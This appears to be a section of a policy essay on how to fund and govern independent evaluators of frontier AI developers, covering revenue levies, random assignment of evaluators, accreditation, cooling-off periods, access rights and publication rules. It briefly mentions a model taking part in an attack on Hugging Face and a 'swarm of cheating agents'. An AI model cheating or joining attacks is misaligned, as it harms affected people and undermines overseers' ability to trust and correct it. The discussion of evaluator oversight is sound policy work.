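METR spent $8,234,524 in 2024. Suppose a law made the five developers that have worked with it on risk assessments (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon) cover that sum in proportion to their revenue. If each earned only $500 million, the level at which the Illinois audit duty begins, the levy would be 0.33% of revenue, or about $1.65 million each. Any higher revenue makes the rate lower. With invented revenues that add up to $100 billion, it falls to about 0.008%, or $82 on every million dollars:

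| Developer | Revenue | Share of METR's 2024 spending |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 billion | $82,000 |
| B | $4 billion | $329,000 |
| C | $15 billion | $1,235,000 |
| D | $30 billion | $2,470,000 |
| E | $50 billion | $4,117,000 |

The real cost would be higher, because METR has grown since 2024 and gets its tokens for free. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR spent them on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. A fund could at least pay for the credits, so that a company couldn't limit an investigation by providing too few.

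A state agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to administer, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Just keeping a register of auditors and handling complaints about them could therefore cost about as much each year as running METR did in 2024.

Even so, the sums are tiny for these companies. If the levy had to raise $71 million a year, the amount donors committed to METR in the six months to August 2026, the rate in the example would still be only 0.07%. Developers may have good objections to a levy, but they can't plausibly call it unaffordable.

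Legislators setting a levy on AI developers would have to decide which revenue counts. Illinois includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates when it applies the $500 million threshold. A levy on the same basis would fall mostly on Amazon, Google and Meta because of their retail and advertising revenue, even if OpenAI's and Anthropic's models needed the most testing. Kalkar and colleagues would adjust fees for the expected amount of evaluation work, which seems fairer.

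In the example, Developer E provides half the money. If it could leave the fund or renegotiate its contribution every year, the evaluators would have a new reason to treat it gently. The law would have to fix the contribution formula and give someone the power to enforce it. It would also have to settle whether the fund must hire METR, who could stop METR from publishing, and what METR could inspect, because a developer could pay its full levy and still refuse to open its training records.

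### Taking the choice away from the developer

Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies knew this, and many risky mortgage securities ended up with top ratings.

A company can do something similar even when every evaluator is honest. If it could choose among the five evaluators in the earlier example, whose estimates ran from 1% to 5%, it could pick the one whose estimate was 1%. If a third body assigned the evaluator at random, the estimate would average 3%. But if the company could reject one evaluator without giving a reason, it would reject the most pessimistic, and the average would fall to 2.5%. With two rejections, it would fall to 2%.

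Kalkar and colleagues would let companies object to an assignment only if they could document a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan with their question, their methods and the evidence they needed. A committee with fixed terms would choose among the qualified bidders by competition or rotation, rather than on price alone.

Assigning evaluators to companies does more than pooled funding to address an evaluator's hope of being invited back, because the company no longer chooses who evaluates it. Assignment can also keep evaluators from assessing companies where they have friends. A committee that knew about METR's ties to Anthropic could assign METR to Google and another evaluator to Anthropic.

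But there would be a strong incentive to control the committee. Two federal proposals from the summer of 2026, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, would have the Commerce Department or its AI centre license IVOs. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at a supposedly independent division of that department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

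An administration could influence evaluations without altering any report. It could license only undemanding firms if it wanted the industry to police itself, or assign the harshest licensed evaluator to a company it wanted to punish.

A Federation of American Scientists memo argues that two Supreme Court cases, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. It therefore proposes that agencies oversee private auditors instead of testing models themselves. This would protect the testing better than the choice of tester, because a federal clearinghouse would still choose the auditors.

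A private administrator would be harder for a president to pressure. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an independent nonprofit, partly because competitors that pool their money can face antitrust problems. However, the nonprofit would take advice from both industry and civil society, and whoever appointed its board could still influence its choices.

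A public lottery among all qualified evaluators would leave the least room for favouritism. It would sometimes match a company with a less than ideal evaluator, which could be a problem because few people in the field know how to investigate a swarm of cheating agents. Separate lotteries for different specialties could reduce this problem. Anyone who wanted to rig the selection would then have to do it by influencing who qualified.

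### Who qualifies?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a private market of commercial and nonprofit auditors, overseen by a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. The paper calls for standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. It also calls for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies' money, but does not recommend a particular one.

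The January 2026 paper has more than forty authors, including people from METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and Transluce, so the likely auditors helped design the system that would audit them. The authors aren't all natural allies; one, Dean Ball, later singled out Amodei's admission that Anthropic chooses what to publish. Authors did not necessarily endorse every claim, and the paper's proposals would burden evaluators as well as developers.

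Accreditation is good at removing incompetent or dishonest auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would have an oversight body inspect some evaluations chosen at random and some high-stakes ones, and make evaluators redo unsupported work at their own expense. They also borrow an idea from forensic laboratories, slipping simulated cases into an evaluator's ordinary work to see how well it does when it doesn't know it is being checked. Including some harmless cases would help catch evaluators who exaggerate risks as well as careless ones.

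Accreditation can also turn one group's habits into an entry requirement. Under the Tech Policy Press plan, evaluators would need a track record in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). This is reasonable, but it favours existing evaluators, who have the longest records. California's SB 813 requires the state to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, two groups that critics suspect of being too close to each other. The agency must also consult academics, labour groups and consumer advocates as appropriate, but their influence will depend largely on how seriously the agency takes their advice.

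Accreditation does not reduce an auditor's incentive to please a company whose contract it wants renewed, but an accredited auditor could lose its licence if it goes too far.

### Shares and cooling-off periods

Bans on equity are the easiest safeguard to enforce. Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate relative directly owned shares in it. This would exclude the researcher in the earlier example, whose husband owned $500,000 of Anthropic stock, from evaluating Anthropic. She could keep an index fund, since the ban covers only direct holdings. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate, so Apollo would have to choose between evaluating a developer and selling it Watcher.

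These bans would change little at METR, where friendships and future jobs are the more serious temptations. A cooling-off period would better address the temptation of future jobs. It makes people wait before auditing a company they worked for, or before joining one they audited. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions.

Earlier versions of California's AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars this only during the audit. An auditor can therefore write a lenient report and start negotiating for a job with the company days later, as long as nobody can show that the talks began earlier. The legislature kept the waiting period for people who move from a company to an auditor, though those moves are often less of a concern.

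Restoring the longer ban could deter talented people whom evaluators can't easily replace. Developers pay much more than evaluators, and some people may join an evaluator partly because it could lead to a job at a developer. A fund could make the year's wait less of a deterrent by paying departing staff during it. Paying five people a year the 2024 salary of METR's best-paid employee would cost about $1.2 million, which the levy could easily cover.

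California's version of the waiting period for former employees is narrow, so it restricts evaluators less than it seems to. The researcher who left Anthropic eight months ago would have to wait another four months, but only to audit work for which she had material responsibility. She could audit another developer immediately. She could probably also tell her colleagues how Anthropic's systems work, since the rule bars her from performing the audit but has no provision about giving advice.

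No cooling-off period deals with the friendships at Constellation. They don't end after 12 months, and people can make new ones during the wait.

### Access, computing power and publication

Money and assignment don't help much if the developer controls everything the evaluator needs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the power to design an evaluation from control of the resources it needs, such as computing power, funding and access to the model. The paper covers twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In one exercise, Singapore and Britain led the testing. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran any of the models.

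In the African projects and the joint exercises, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. METR has far more money than most of these projects, but its position is similar in that it designs its own tests while the developers own the models and supply the tokens.

The paper counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but counts a provider's free credits as only partly under its control. That seems right while a grant lasts, but over a longer period it overstates the control of an evaluator like Epoch AI, which gets most of its money from one foundation. The paper does treat continuity as a separate requirement, and a levy set by law would provide it better than credits or grants.

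Evaluators' access to company information needs its own legal backing. Illinois gives auditors a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require auditors to read the materials on its premises and can restrict their notes. Kalkar and colleagues propose settling access disputes through binding arbitration. If information were still missing, the evaluator could formally find the evidence insufficient, so a company couldn't pass by withholding records that would have made it fail.

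Brundage and colleagues would label each audit with one of four assurance levels, according to how much the auditor had to rely on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The labels wouldn't improve auditors' access, but they would stop a company from presenting a quick check as a thorough inspection.

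Access required by law could also be worse than voluntary access. Anthropic chose to give METR's embedded team wide access. A company forced to admit an evaluator may hand over only what the law requires, through its lawyers. The evaluator would then miss the chance remarks and stray messages that make embedding valuable. The best arrangement may be to combine compulsory audits with voluntary embedding for evaluators the company trusts.

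Guaranteed publication would prevent a developer from vetoing a report, as Anthropic could have done with METR's October review of its misalignment risks. In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. It may redact only to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow.

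But the company makes the redactions, and the Act doesn't give the auditor a right to comment on them publicly. Even the state's emergency management agency and attorney general get a redacted copy. METR negotiated better terms with Anthropic for its November assessment, which let it say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Illinois could fix this by giving the regulator the full text and letting the auditor publish a note on the redactions.

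Kalkar and colleagues would give the full findings to the company and the oversight body, and give the public a structured statement of the scope, overall result and limitations. This would protect secrets and ensure that someone outside the company sees everything. But readers would learn much less than they do now from METR's best reports, and a sceptic who wanted to check the reasoning would have to trust the oversight body instead of METR.

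### Evaluators who disagree with one another

Pooled funding, assignment and cooling-off periods would do little to change evaluators' shared beliefs. If nearly everyone who can do the work learned it in the AI safety community, even a fair lottery will mostly pick people from that community. For example, if one of ten accredited evaluators came from outside it, a lottery that picks three for each model would include that evaluator only 30% of the time.

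Kalkar and colleagues say that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones, and they leave the remedy to further research. They do suggest that legislators should decide which risks need independent evaluation, so that evaluators can't set the agenda. This would limit the influence of evaluators' beliefs, but legislators can share those beliefs. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk largely matches the AI safety community's main worries. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons, autonomous crimes or attacks, or a loss of control.

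The better remedy is to reserve places for people who disagree. An assigning body could routinely have METR, a commercial firm and a team of sceptics examine the same model, as in the comparison described earlier. They would publish separately, because teams writing a joint report tend to settle on wording that nobody objects to.

Using three evaluators would also protect against some failures of the other safeguards. If a White House or a company placed one friendly evaluator, the other two reports would make its leniency easier to spot. Three teams would cost about three times as much as one, but the levy in the example would be only about 0.025% of revenue.

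Finding sceptics would be harder than paying them, since few people with the skills may want to spend years looking for a danger they doubt. A fund could help by training capable sceptics and offering them multi-year contracts. Developers would also have to give more people access to their systems, and each extra team would make a leak more likely. Developers could reasonably ask for strict security checks, provided that someone else decided who passed.
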